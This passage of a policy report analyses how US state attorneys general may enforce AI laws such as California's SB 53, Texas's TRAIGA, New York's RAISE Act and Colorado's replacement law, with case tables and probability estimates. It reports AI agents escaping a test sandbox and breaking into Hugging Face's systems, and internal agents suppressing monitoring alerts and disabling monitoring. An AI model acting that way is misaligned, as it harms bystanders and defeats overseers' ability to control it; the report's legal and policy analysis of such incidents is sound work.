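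The main reason to use TRAIGA despite all this is its penalties, which, unlike those in most of the privacy statutes, have minimums. A thousand uncurable violations would cost a company between $80 million and $200 million. The same number would cost at most $10 million under the DTPA, Texas's general consumer protection law, at the $10,000 rate the state cited in the Meta case. An attorney general with strong evidence of intent would want both laws in the complaint. One who could show only that a company made a misleading claim about safety would use the DTPA, which doesn't require comparable intent for every claim and has no 60-day cure period.

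### What California would have to prove

SB 53 does not require the state to prove intent or injury. It concerns catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control.

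The penalties apply to "large frontier developers". Such a company has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Smaller developers of equally powerful models have some of the same duties, but the penalty section does not mention them. The state must show that a large developer did at least one of these things:

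- It failed to publish or send a required document, or its document lacked required content.
- It made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about following its own framework.
- It failed to report a critical safety incident.
- It failed to comply with its own framework.

A framework is the company's published account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Suppose a framework promises outside testing before the release of any model that could help build a biological weapon. With each new model, the company must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. If the report shows that the company released such a model without outside testing, most of the evidence the attorney general needs will be on the company's own website. Critics have already accused OpenAI of breaching SB 53.

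This makes an SB 53 case more like the Sephora case than like an intent case under TRAIGA. California's attorney general has mostly pursued privacy violations that staff could see from outside, and a broken written promise is similarly visible. Staff would need more technical knowledge to judge whether a promise was broken, though, because deciding whether a model crossed a risk threshold is much harder than clicking an opt-out link.

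The company also chooses what to promise, because the act requires each framework to cover ten subjects but sets no minimum standard for most of them. A framework that says the company "may consider" outside testing is very hard to breach. A company can weaken its promises if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. It may redact documents to protect trade secrets or security, but it must keep the originals for five years, so the attorney general could still demand them.

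#### Incident reports

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from public records requests. The act lets the attorney general share incident reports with other officials, which implies that the attorney general can obtain them, but it does not require the Office of Emergency Services to forward each one.

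A late report is fairly easy to prove, because the company's own records show when it discovered the incident. An incident that a company never reports is much harder to find. Few events will qualify, because most of the definition requires actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

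An earlier version of SB 53 was stricter. Amendments limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, protected false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For the smallest company the bill counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The attorney general's office would therefore bring an SB 53 case more for publicity, precedent or a change in conduct than for the money.

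#### Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation

SB 53 gives a right of action to one group, employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* describes this as a private right of action that lets employees recover attorneys' fees if they win.

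The employee must first show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. This demanding standard helps employees considerably.

The right covers only retaliation, so an employee who discovers that a company has ignored its framework cannot sue to make it comply. But the employee can give the attorney general documents that no outsider could find, and a retaliation suit could make some of them public. From January 2027, the attorney general must also publish anonymized information each year about employees' reports, which will make it harder for an office that receives many of them to explain why it has brought no case.

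### New York adds a filing that is easy to check

New York's RAISE Act copies most of SB 53's definitions and duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California gives them 15 days. The act bars private suits over violations.

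A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system, and large developers will pay for it. Each developer must file a statement with the office naming its owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. After a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day the filing is missing or false, without going to court.

California's experience with data brokers suggests that this filing duty will be the easiest part of the act to enforce, because it resembles the registration rule that produced most of the privacy agency's 17 broker cases. But it may produce few cases, since there are far fewer large AI developers than data brokers and a company with more than $500 million in revenue has little reason to skip a form. The attorney general still handles cases about the content of a safety framework, and the new office may send incident reports to the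 attorney general.

New York also weakened the RAISE Act before it could take effect, so no attorney general had been able to use the original version. The original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a company's first violation and $30 million for each later one. The amendment cut both maximums by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

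### Colorado's first AI law ended unused

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, was the first in the country to impose broad obligations on developers and users of "high-risk" AI, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The law required them to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and required annual impact assessments. The legislature postponed its start date from February to June 30, 2026, to allow time for revisions.

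In April 2026, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to block Colorado's 2024 AI law. Two weeks later, the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes this as the first federal move to invalidate a state AI law under an executive order that President Trump had signed in December. On May 14, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced the law.

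The lawsuit very likely added to the pressure for repeal, but the law already faced opposition. Attorney General Phil Weiser, its enforcer, was skeptical of it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, and critics had argued that its duties would stifle innovation. The delay gave these opponents more time, because a law that takes effect two years after passage leaves the legislature at least one more regular session to amend or repeal it.

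The replacement drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. A company must instead tell people before it uses covered software to influence a major decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role. That person can then ask for help correcting inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, for a human to review the decision. These duties are easier to verify than reasonable care. For example, an investigator can apply for a job or an apartment and see whether a notice appears.

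#### What does the reported suspension cover?

In October 2026, Mills wrote that enforcement in Colorado was "currently suspended". This description is too broad because it combines a promise by the attorney general with an April court order.

Weiser made the promise in a joint motion with xAI and the Justice Department. As quoted by StateScoop, the motion said he did not intend to enforce the 2024 law, or any law replacing it, "until after the rulemaking process has concluded". The promise therefore also covers the new law until its rules are final.

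The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) tied its order to the same rules, giving xAI 28 days after their final adoption to request a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues. If Weiser adopts the rules on December 31, xAI will have until January 28, 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order also shields from investigation and penalties any alleged violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

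Law firms disagree about whom the order protects. Squire Patton Boggs describes it as preventing the attorney general from enforcing the law, without limiting this to xAI, while Jenner & Block describes an agreement not to enforce the law against xAI. The narrower reading is more likely because the judge wrote that the stay "does not negatively impact nonparties", according to MLex's *Colorado AG's agreement to pause enforcement of state AI law* (2026). A stay for every company would have affected the many Coloradans the law was meant to protect.

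The arguments over the new rules also fit the narrower reading. In October, Weiser's office told businesses it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while they worked to comply. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement would not bind future decisions, and asked for twelve more months or a formal grace period. The Chamber would have had little reason to ask if a court had already suspended enforcement for everyone.

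So xAI is probably safe from a Colorado suit until two weeks after a ruling that may come well into 2027. Other companies probably lose their protection once the rules are final.

#### Will the replacement start on time?

The Colorado Attorney General's office proposed rules on August 11, held a hearing on October 26 and must adopt final rules by January 1, 2027, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology companies, banks and other businesses complained at the hearing about the short time to comply. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the law to take effect on January 1.

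The rules also cover a separate Colorado law on chatbots, which takes effect the same day. Chatbot operators must report to the attorney general each year on how well their safeguards work, so the office will receive evidence about these companies without first investigating them.

Weiser leaves office in January, and his assurances about enforcement will not bind his successor, Jena Griswold. If the attorney general's office sends a notice on January 1, shortly before Griswold takes over, an ordinary case could begin in early March, after the 60-day cure period. The office can skip that period if it can show a company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly.

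Money is a bigger constraint. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would require 0.4 of a full-time position. California's privacy enforcers have brought about one public case for every two years of a lawyer's time. At that rate, 0.4 of a lawyer would bring about one case every five years, even without any work on rules or cure letters. Griswold can assign more staff, but only by taking them from other work.

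Colorado will at least make its early enforcement easier to measure. In January of 2028 and 2029, the attorney general must report how many suits the office filed, how many cure periods it offered and how many companies failed to use them. The reporting duty and the cure period both end in 2030. Few states have to publish such counts for their privacy laws.

### Other threats to state AI laws

xAI has also challenged a California law that requires AI developers to publish information about their training data. In Minnesota it asked a federal court to block a ban on "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people, before the ban took effect on August 1, 2026. Attorney General Keith Ellison opposed an emergency order, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *X.AI LLC v. Keith Ellison* (2026). One company has thus taken on AI laws in three states,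 and other developers would benefit from its victories without paying for the lawsuits.

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a 2022 law on children's privacy online that only the attorney general could enforce, shows how long such a suit can delay enforcement. A trade group for internet companies sued, and a federal judge blocked the law in September 2023, more than nine months before companies had to comply. In 2024 an appeals court upheld the part of that order concerning reports on whether online services might expose children to harmful content. The judge blocked the whole law again in March 2025, so the attorney general still could not enforce it about two and a half years after it passed.

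The appeals court objected that the state was forcing companies to give opinions about controversial speech. An AI developer could make a similar argument against having to publish its views on catastrophic risk. SB 53 is probably less vulnerable to that argument than the children's law because it concerns weapons, crime and loss of control and lets companies write their own policies, but a court could still disagree.

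#### The federal government

The executive order behind the Justice Department's Colorado intervention dates from December 11, 2025. It directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also called for a litigation task force at the Justice Department. The president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the task force has to persuade a court to block each law separately.

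The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when federal law against deception overrides state AI rules. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that the resulting proposal named Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the legislature had repealed two months earlier. A final policy statement would only give the agency's view of the law, but it could strengthen a company's argument in court or make a cautious attorney general less willing to bring a case.

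Congress could do much more, since one act could displace all four state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Supporters of preemption kept proposing bills, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. A new proposal might meet less resistance if it paired preemption with federal safety rules.

California and Texas have prepared for possible federal preemption. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard that California has approved as at least equivalent. Governor Greg Abbott attached a statement to the signed copy of *H.B. No. 149* (2025) saying that if federal law bars states from enforcing AI rules, he will tell executive agencies to do what is needed to protect Texas's federal funding. Texans elect their attorney general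 separately, so the governor could not simply order the office to drop a TRAIGA case. A threat to federal funding would still put the attorney general under heavy pressure, and the office could avoid the dispute by suing under the DTPA instead.

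## What have attorneys general done about AI so far, and under which laws?

By early December 2026, twelve state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Kentucky had sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, and Virginia had sued the companies behind the chatbot Grok. The states relied mainly on general consumer protection laws, and none is known to have alleged a violation of a state AI law.

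This is weaker evidence about the AI laws than it might seem, because only two of the twelve states that sued OpenAI had one of the best-known AI laws in force. Texas had TRAIGA but left it out of its suit. California had SB 53, and it is less clear whether the state's case depends on that law.

### Sixteen actions, twelve of them against OpenAI

Several of the suits respond to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI software. The table covers prominent cases, so a small settlement under TRAIGA or Utah's AI disclosure law could be missing.

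| Date | Case | Trigger, and time until the state acted | Laws pleaded | Remedy | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Texas and Pieces Technologies | Claims about a healthcare product; time unknown | DTPA | Accurate disclosures | Settled |
| January 2026 | Kentucky v. Character.AI | Harm to children; no single event | Consumer protection and privacy laws | Penalties, product changes | No outcome reported |
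| June 1, 2026 | Florida v. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman | Shooting at Florida State University in April 2025; 13 months | Consumer protection law, negligence, product liability, fraud, public nuisance | Up to $10,000 per violation, damages, limits on children's data | No outcome reported |
| October 14, 2026 | Eight states v. OpenAI, in separate suits | Harm to users; Hugging Face incident, 3 months | Laws against unfair and deceptive practices | Penalties, safeguards | No outcome reported |
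| October 23, 2026 | Texas v. OpenAI and Altman | Texas teenager's death in 2025; at least 9 months | DTPA, SCOPE Act | Up to $10,000 per violation, ban on use by minors, outside approval of new models | No outcome reported |
| November 16, 2026 | California v. OpenAI | Hugging Face incident; 4 months | Unfair Competition Law, public nuisance | Penalties, court orders | No outcome reported |
| November 2026 | Oregon v. OpenAI | Statements to parents about safety; no single event | Law against deception | $2.035 billion | No outcome reported |
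| November 2026 | Virginia and Oregon, separately, over Grok | Sexual deepfakes; about 10 months | Consumer protection laws | Up to $2,500 per violation in Virginia | No outcome reported |

California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face incident. The state took 21 months from announcing its sweep of streaming services to reach a settlement with Sling TV. This comparison makes the AI case look faster than it is, because it sets the time to file a lawsuit against the time to reach a settlement. The OpenAI case was also easier to start because the company had already said publicly that its models were responsible, so the attorney general's office didn't have to discover the conduct.

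Texas reached its settlement with Pieces before TRAIGA existed, in an ordinary deception case. The state accused the company of making false and misleading statements about its generative AI products for healthcare, and Paxton called the agreement the first of its kind, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations*.

Kentucky's suit set more of a pattern. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* notes that the private firm representing the state had a leading role in the lawsuits over opioids and social media addiction. It correctly predicted many more chatbot cases in 2026.

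Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The complaint's ten counts include four for deceptive and unfair practices, two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The product liability claims are the most ambitious. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless, but Florida must first persuade a court that a chatbot is a product. PPC Land (2026) reported on the day of the filing that the complaint also seeks damages and the return of profits, and names Altman personally.

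Other states could reuse Florida's work. In its complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office wrote that "mass shooters have been aided and abetted in deadly rampages", and also listed suicides, professional humiliation and lost critical thinking skills. In October, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton's office announced its own suit with almost the same passage, but wrote that the chatbot "fakes" compassion where Florida had written "feigns". A state suing under an AI statute that no other state has can't borrow a complaint this way, which gives busy offices another reason to prefer the older laws.

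The largest group filed on October 14, when Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The suits also cover the company's loss of control over its agents, according to Campbell's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* (2026). The states seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026).

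OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. In August it had introduced a teen version of ChatGPT with parental controls. Those controls may help the company argue against an injunction, but they aren't a defense to claims about what it told the public before August.

Nine of the twelve attorneys general who sued OpenAI are Republicans. The other three, from Arizona, Oregon and California, are Democrats. By comparison, 42 attorneys general sued Meta in 2023.

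### Texas had an AI law and did not use it

Texas sued OpenAI in Collin County almost ten months after TRAIGA took effect. *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), an article on the small AI news site Bot Mutiny, reports that the petition has one count under the DTPA and one under the SCOPE Act, the state's child online safety law. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* also describes it as a consumer protection case.

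Texas alleges that ChatGPT "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety", and TRAIGA bans AI that intentionally aims to encourage self-harm. But to use that ban, Paxton would have to prove that OpenAI wanted its users to hurt themselves, and a company that wants people to keep using its product has no obvious reason to want that. Under the DTPA, Texas can instead argue that OpenAI misled people about the product's safety.

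The Texas office also reads the DTPA very broadly. Bracewell and Syed explain that, in the state's view, it may pursue a deceptive practice even if no consumer relied on the statement or was harmed by it, and even if the statement was old or obscure. If courts accept this reading, an office can start a case against an AI company from the company's public statements, without proving how the model caused a particular death.

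Timing was another reason to use the older law, because two of the events Texas cites happened in 2025, before TRAIGA took effect in January 2026. One was the death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager, after ChatGPT allegedly told him that a combination of drugs was safe. The other was the shooting at Florida State University. A third example, a mass shooting, took place in British Columbia, Canada.

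TRAIGA's 60-day cure period is a less convincing explanation for the lack of a TRAIGA claim. On August 3, 2026, Paxton joined a letter threatening OpenAI. If he had sent a TRAIGA notice the same day, the period would have ended on October 2, three weeks before he sued. He may have sent one, since these notices are usually private. Texas could then add a TRAIGA claim later, as it warned television makers it would add claims under its privacy law.

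The office does enforce some recent technology statutes, including the SCOPE Act. Paxton had already sued Snap under both that act and the DTPA, according to Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety*, so his lawyers could start from that complaint. Texas alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age verification and that OpenAI does not give parents the tools the act requires. OpenAI may reply that the legislature meant the act to cover social networks, not chatbots.

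Texas is asking for more than either TRAIGA or SB 53 requires of a developer. According to WBAP's *Paxton Sues OpenAI And Sam Altman Over Suicide Claims* (2026), it wants the court to bar minors in the state from using ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from releasing any new model to Texans until a court-approved evaluator has reviewed its safety. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required safety testing before the release of some models. Paxton is asking a judge to impose a similar rule without new legislation. The judge may well refuse, because requiring approval of every future model goes far beyond correcting misleading statements.

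#### Did Paxton choose OpenAI for political reasons?

Paxton sued OpenAI eleven days before the election, while Elon Musk, who competes with OpenAI, was funding Paxton's Senate campaign. Klibanoff noted that Texas had taken no action against Musk over Grok, even though users had made pornographic deepfakes with it, including of children, and California had opened an investigation.

Klibanoff reports no reply from Paxton on this point. Paxton had also pursued other large technology companies over children's safety, which partly defends him. Eight attorneys general without the same connection had also sued OpenAI nine days earlier, so his suit was not unusual.

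The political explanation is stronger for why Texas did not sue over Grok. Virginia sued over Grok under a consumer protection law much like the DTPA, so Texas probably had a legal basis to sue too. But Texas could still have been working on a case in private, and limited staff or different evidence might explain the delay.

### California v. OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16. In the caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General's Office cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance.

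A public nuisance interferes with a right shared by the whole community, as a blocked road or a polluted river does. The state can ask a court to make whoever is responsible remove it. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who depends on a computer connected to the internet. Nuisance law fits this conduct better than consumer law does, because Hugging Face was harmed as a bystander, not as a customer whom OpenAI had deceived. But a series of separate break-ins looks less like a continuing nuisance than a polluted river does, so the state will probably have to show that the danger persists.

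California has some evidence for this. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its tests under strict control, then ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). His objection has some merit, as Mission Local reports that the public has since learned of incidents involving frontier systems at Anthropic and Meta too. But other companies' failures are not a legal defense, and they may only mean that those companies will be sued next. In September, Bonta had said his office was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*).

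California's case against OpenAI differs from the state's nine CCPA actions, all of which the attorney general's office had settled by the time it announced them. A dispute over evidence may partly explain the difference. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of answering its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. A lawsuit gives the state stronger ways to obtain documents and a judge to enforce its requests.

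The lawsuit will also need a lot of staff. The complaint lists eight state lawyers besides Bonta, while the office's entire privacy unit has about seven. The eight won't all work on the case full time, but one contested suit against a large AI company could easily take as much work as several opt-out settlements.

#### Why SB 53 did not fit the incident

The Hugging Face break-in did not kill or injure anyone, so most of SB 53's incident-reporting requirements did not apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

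Whether that exclusion applies is arguable. It covers tests that a developer designs to provoke a model into deceiving the developer, but OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking ability, and the models were not supposed to leave the test. Even if the exclusion does not apply, the state would have to prove that the models deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Suing under the Unfair Competition Law avoids both disputes.

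State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but thinks more work remains. In August, OpenAI asked California to add to the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). The company had opposed Wiener's stricter 2024 bill (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

### Borrowing SB 53 through an older law

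California could still use SB 53 indirectly. The state's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and violating almost any other law counts as an unlawful practice. Under this approach, which California lawyers call borrowing, the state proves that the company broke the other law, then seeks a penalty and a court order under the Unfair Competition Law.

In a private suit against OpenAI, the plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT's empathetic, open-ended questions amount to practicing psychotherapy without a license (McGuireWoods, 2025). The Unfair Competition Law lets them argue that OpenAI broke the licensing rules, even though those rules weren't written for chatbots.

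An SB 53 version would work in three steps:

1. OpenAI published a safety framework, as SB 53 requires.
2. It failed to follow the framework, or made a materially misleading statement about it, which SB 53 forbids.
3. That violation is an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

California's allegations would partly support such a claim. The state says that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". But an internal policy may not be part of the published framework, and the state can argue that misleading statements are fraudulent without mentioning SB 53.

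The caption does not show whether California borrows SB 53, because it lists only the laws that create the state's claims. A borrowed law would normally appear in the details of the Unfair Competition Law claim. Neither Barmann nor CyberScoop mentions SB 53 in reporting on the suit, which is weak evidence that the law is not central to the case.

Borrowing SB 53 for a claim under the Unfair Competition Law would count as an action under SB 53 in one important sense, because a judge would have to decide whether OpenAI violated SB 53, and other companies would learn what it requires. But SB 53's own penalties would remain unused. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation and SB 53 up to $1 million, so the state would need 400 violations under the older law to match the maximum penalty for one SB 53 violation. An attorney general with a strong SB 53 case would therefore normally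 plead both. One who only borrowed SB 53 would probably care more about a court order than the money, or doubt that the SB 53 claim could succeed alone.

Private plaintiffs might try the same method, since people who have lost money or property can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. A court would have to decide whether such suits are compatible with SB 53, which lets only the attorney general seek its penalties. If they are, enforcement of SB 53 would depend a little less on the attorney general than its text suggests.

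### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced a possible first test in February 2026, five months before the Hugging Face incident. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required models with this rating to have extra safeguards against acting in ways their developer did not intend.

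OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work alone for long periods. The dispute is therefore about the meaning of a promise that OpenAI wrote and can change. An investigator could read the framework and the model's safety report in an afternoon, but might need months and expert help to show which interpretation is right.

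Ten months later, Bonta's office has brought no publicly known case over the release. It may have accepted OpenAI's reading, or it may still be investigating. Meanwhile, Mission Local reported that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

### Letters and subpoenas

Attorneys general have also pressured AI companies without suing, again mostly using powers that predate the AI laws. After the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, wrote to OpenAI's board in September 2025 about ChatGPT's effects on children. They had unusual leverage because both were reviewing the company's plan to change its corporate structure (Insurance Journal, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). Bonta also said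 the company should verify users' ages.

In January 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of Grok and demanded that its developer, xAI, stop the production of sexual deepfakes. Bloomberg Government reports that 35 attorneys general also wrote to the company. No California suit is known to have followed, although Virginia and Oregon acted in November.

New York and California then led a coalition that began investigating OpenAI in June. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, subpoenaed records on advertising and on how the company keeps users engaged, handles health data and treats minors and older people, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*. OpenAI said it was cooperating. The subpoena's topics would suit an ordinary consumer protection case, and New York's AI law had not yet taken effect.

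The letter Paxton joined on August 3 came from 15 Republican attorneys general (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident, warned it not to punish whistleblowers, and asked it to stop testing models on advanced hacking until it could do so safely. They wrote that OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws but named no AI law, although Texas and Utah both had one.

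Unlike most joint letters, this one was a good predictor of who would sue. Florida had already sued OpenAI, and seven of the other 14 signers sued within twelve weeks. A demand that one company preserve evidence about one event seems to be a much more serious warning than a general appeal to an industry.

California took similar action on its own. In late September, the attorney general's office announced a subpoena in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and it sued seven weeks later. Investigative subpoenas usually stay confidential, so announcing this one was a way to pressure the company.

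## How likely is enforcement of AI laws, against whom and when?

California will probably enforce its AI law, SB 53, before Texas or Colorado enforces theirs. The chance of a first action by the end of 2028 is about one in three under SB 53, one in six under Texas's TRAIGA, and one in nine under Colorado's SB 26-189. New suits against AI companies under older laws are much more likely.

The probabilities in this section are this report's own estimates, based on the privacy record and adjusted by judgment. Readers who disagree with an adjustment can change it and recalculate.

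### From privacy laws to AI laws

Outside California, privacy laws that had not yet been enforced have recently seen about 0.21 first actions per law per year, which implies a 34% chance of a first action within two years. The table starts from this rate and multiplies it by a factor for each way the AI laws differ from those privacy laws. A factor above 1 makes a first action more likely.

| Difference from privacy laws | SB 53 | TRAIGA | SB 26-189 |
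|---|---|---|---|
| Number of regulated companies | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Public attention | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Violations hidden inside companies | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Required reports and notices | 1.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Cure period | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Easier older law for the same conduct | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The office's record and staff | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| All factors multiplied | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| First actions per year | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

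SB 53's penalties apply to perhaps a dozen developers, while a privacy law covers thousands of businesses. Fewer companies means fewer violations, but this lowers the chance of enforcement only modestly, because the attorney general's office can watch each company more closely and needs only one violation to bring a first action.

Attention to AI matters more. Fourteen states took AI companies to court in the first eleven months of 2026, while only five states outside California have ever used a comprehensive privacy law in a public case. Cheng reported that in September Bonta called OpenAI and Anthropic "a top priority for our office". The factor is only 2 because most of this attention has gone into suits under older laws. Colorado gets no increase because software that screens tenants or job applicants has no famous maker and has not yet caused a national scandal.

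Hidden violations make enforcement less likely. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27, about a third. Employees could report hidden violations, but Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) explains that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed the group of employees it protects. TRAIGA has the lowest factor because Texas would usually have to find evidence of a company's intent.

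Required reports expose some of what companies would otherwise keep to themselves. Partly because companies had to report breaches, the first state case under the federal medical privacy law came within eleven months. SB 53's reporting duty is narrower. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents, and that the state also has to work out how to sort the reports.

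A later disclosure comes closer to SB 53's definition of an incident, which can include deceiving the developer. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If these events qualified as incidents and OpenAI reported them to the state on time, it complied with the reporting duty.

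Colorado's required notices go to the people affected, who can then complain. The draft rules would also help the state prove its cases. As Crenshaw describes them, they presume that software materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the outcome matched it. New York City's hiring law has no such presumption, so an employer can conclude that its tool did not matter enough to be covered. Crenshaw's group, the US Chamber of Commerce, wants Colorado to drop the presumption, arguing that a reviewer can independently reach the same answer as the software.

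Cure periods change the estimates only slightly, because most of the privacy laws used to set the starting rate also had them. SB 53 has no cure period, so its estimate goes up slightly.

The older-law factor covers only how much more enforcers rely on older laws in AI cases than in privacy cases, where those laws were also available. None of the sixteen AI actions through November 2026 is known to plead a state AI law. IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance, notes that SB 26-189 leaves Colorado's anti-discrimination and consumer protection laws intact, but the factor is milder for Colorado because those laws were not written to require a notice that software is scoring someone.

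Finally, the likelihood of enforcement depends on which attorney general's office is responsible. California and Texas have both enforced their privacy laws, while Colorado has no clear public case under its privacy law and little money to enforce SB 26-189. The Colorado office's lawyers also have other priorities. By September 2026, the state had filed or joined 80 suits against the Trump administration in about 20 months, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Defending Colorado*.

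The factors are rough, and some overlap. California's willingness to sue, for example, is partly a response to public attention. The first year of SB 53 does little to test the factors, because at a rate of 0.24 first actions a year, there was an 80% chance that the law would go unused for its first eleven months.

### Will the laws last long enough?

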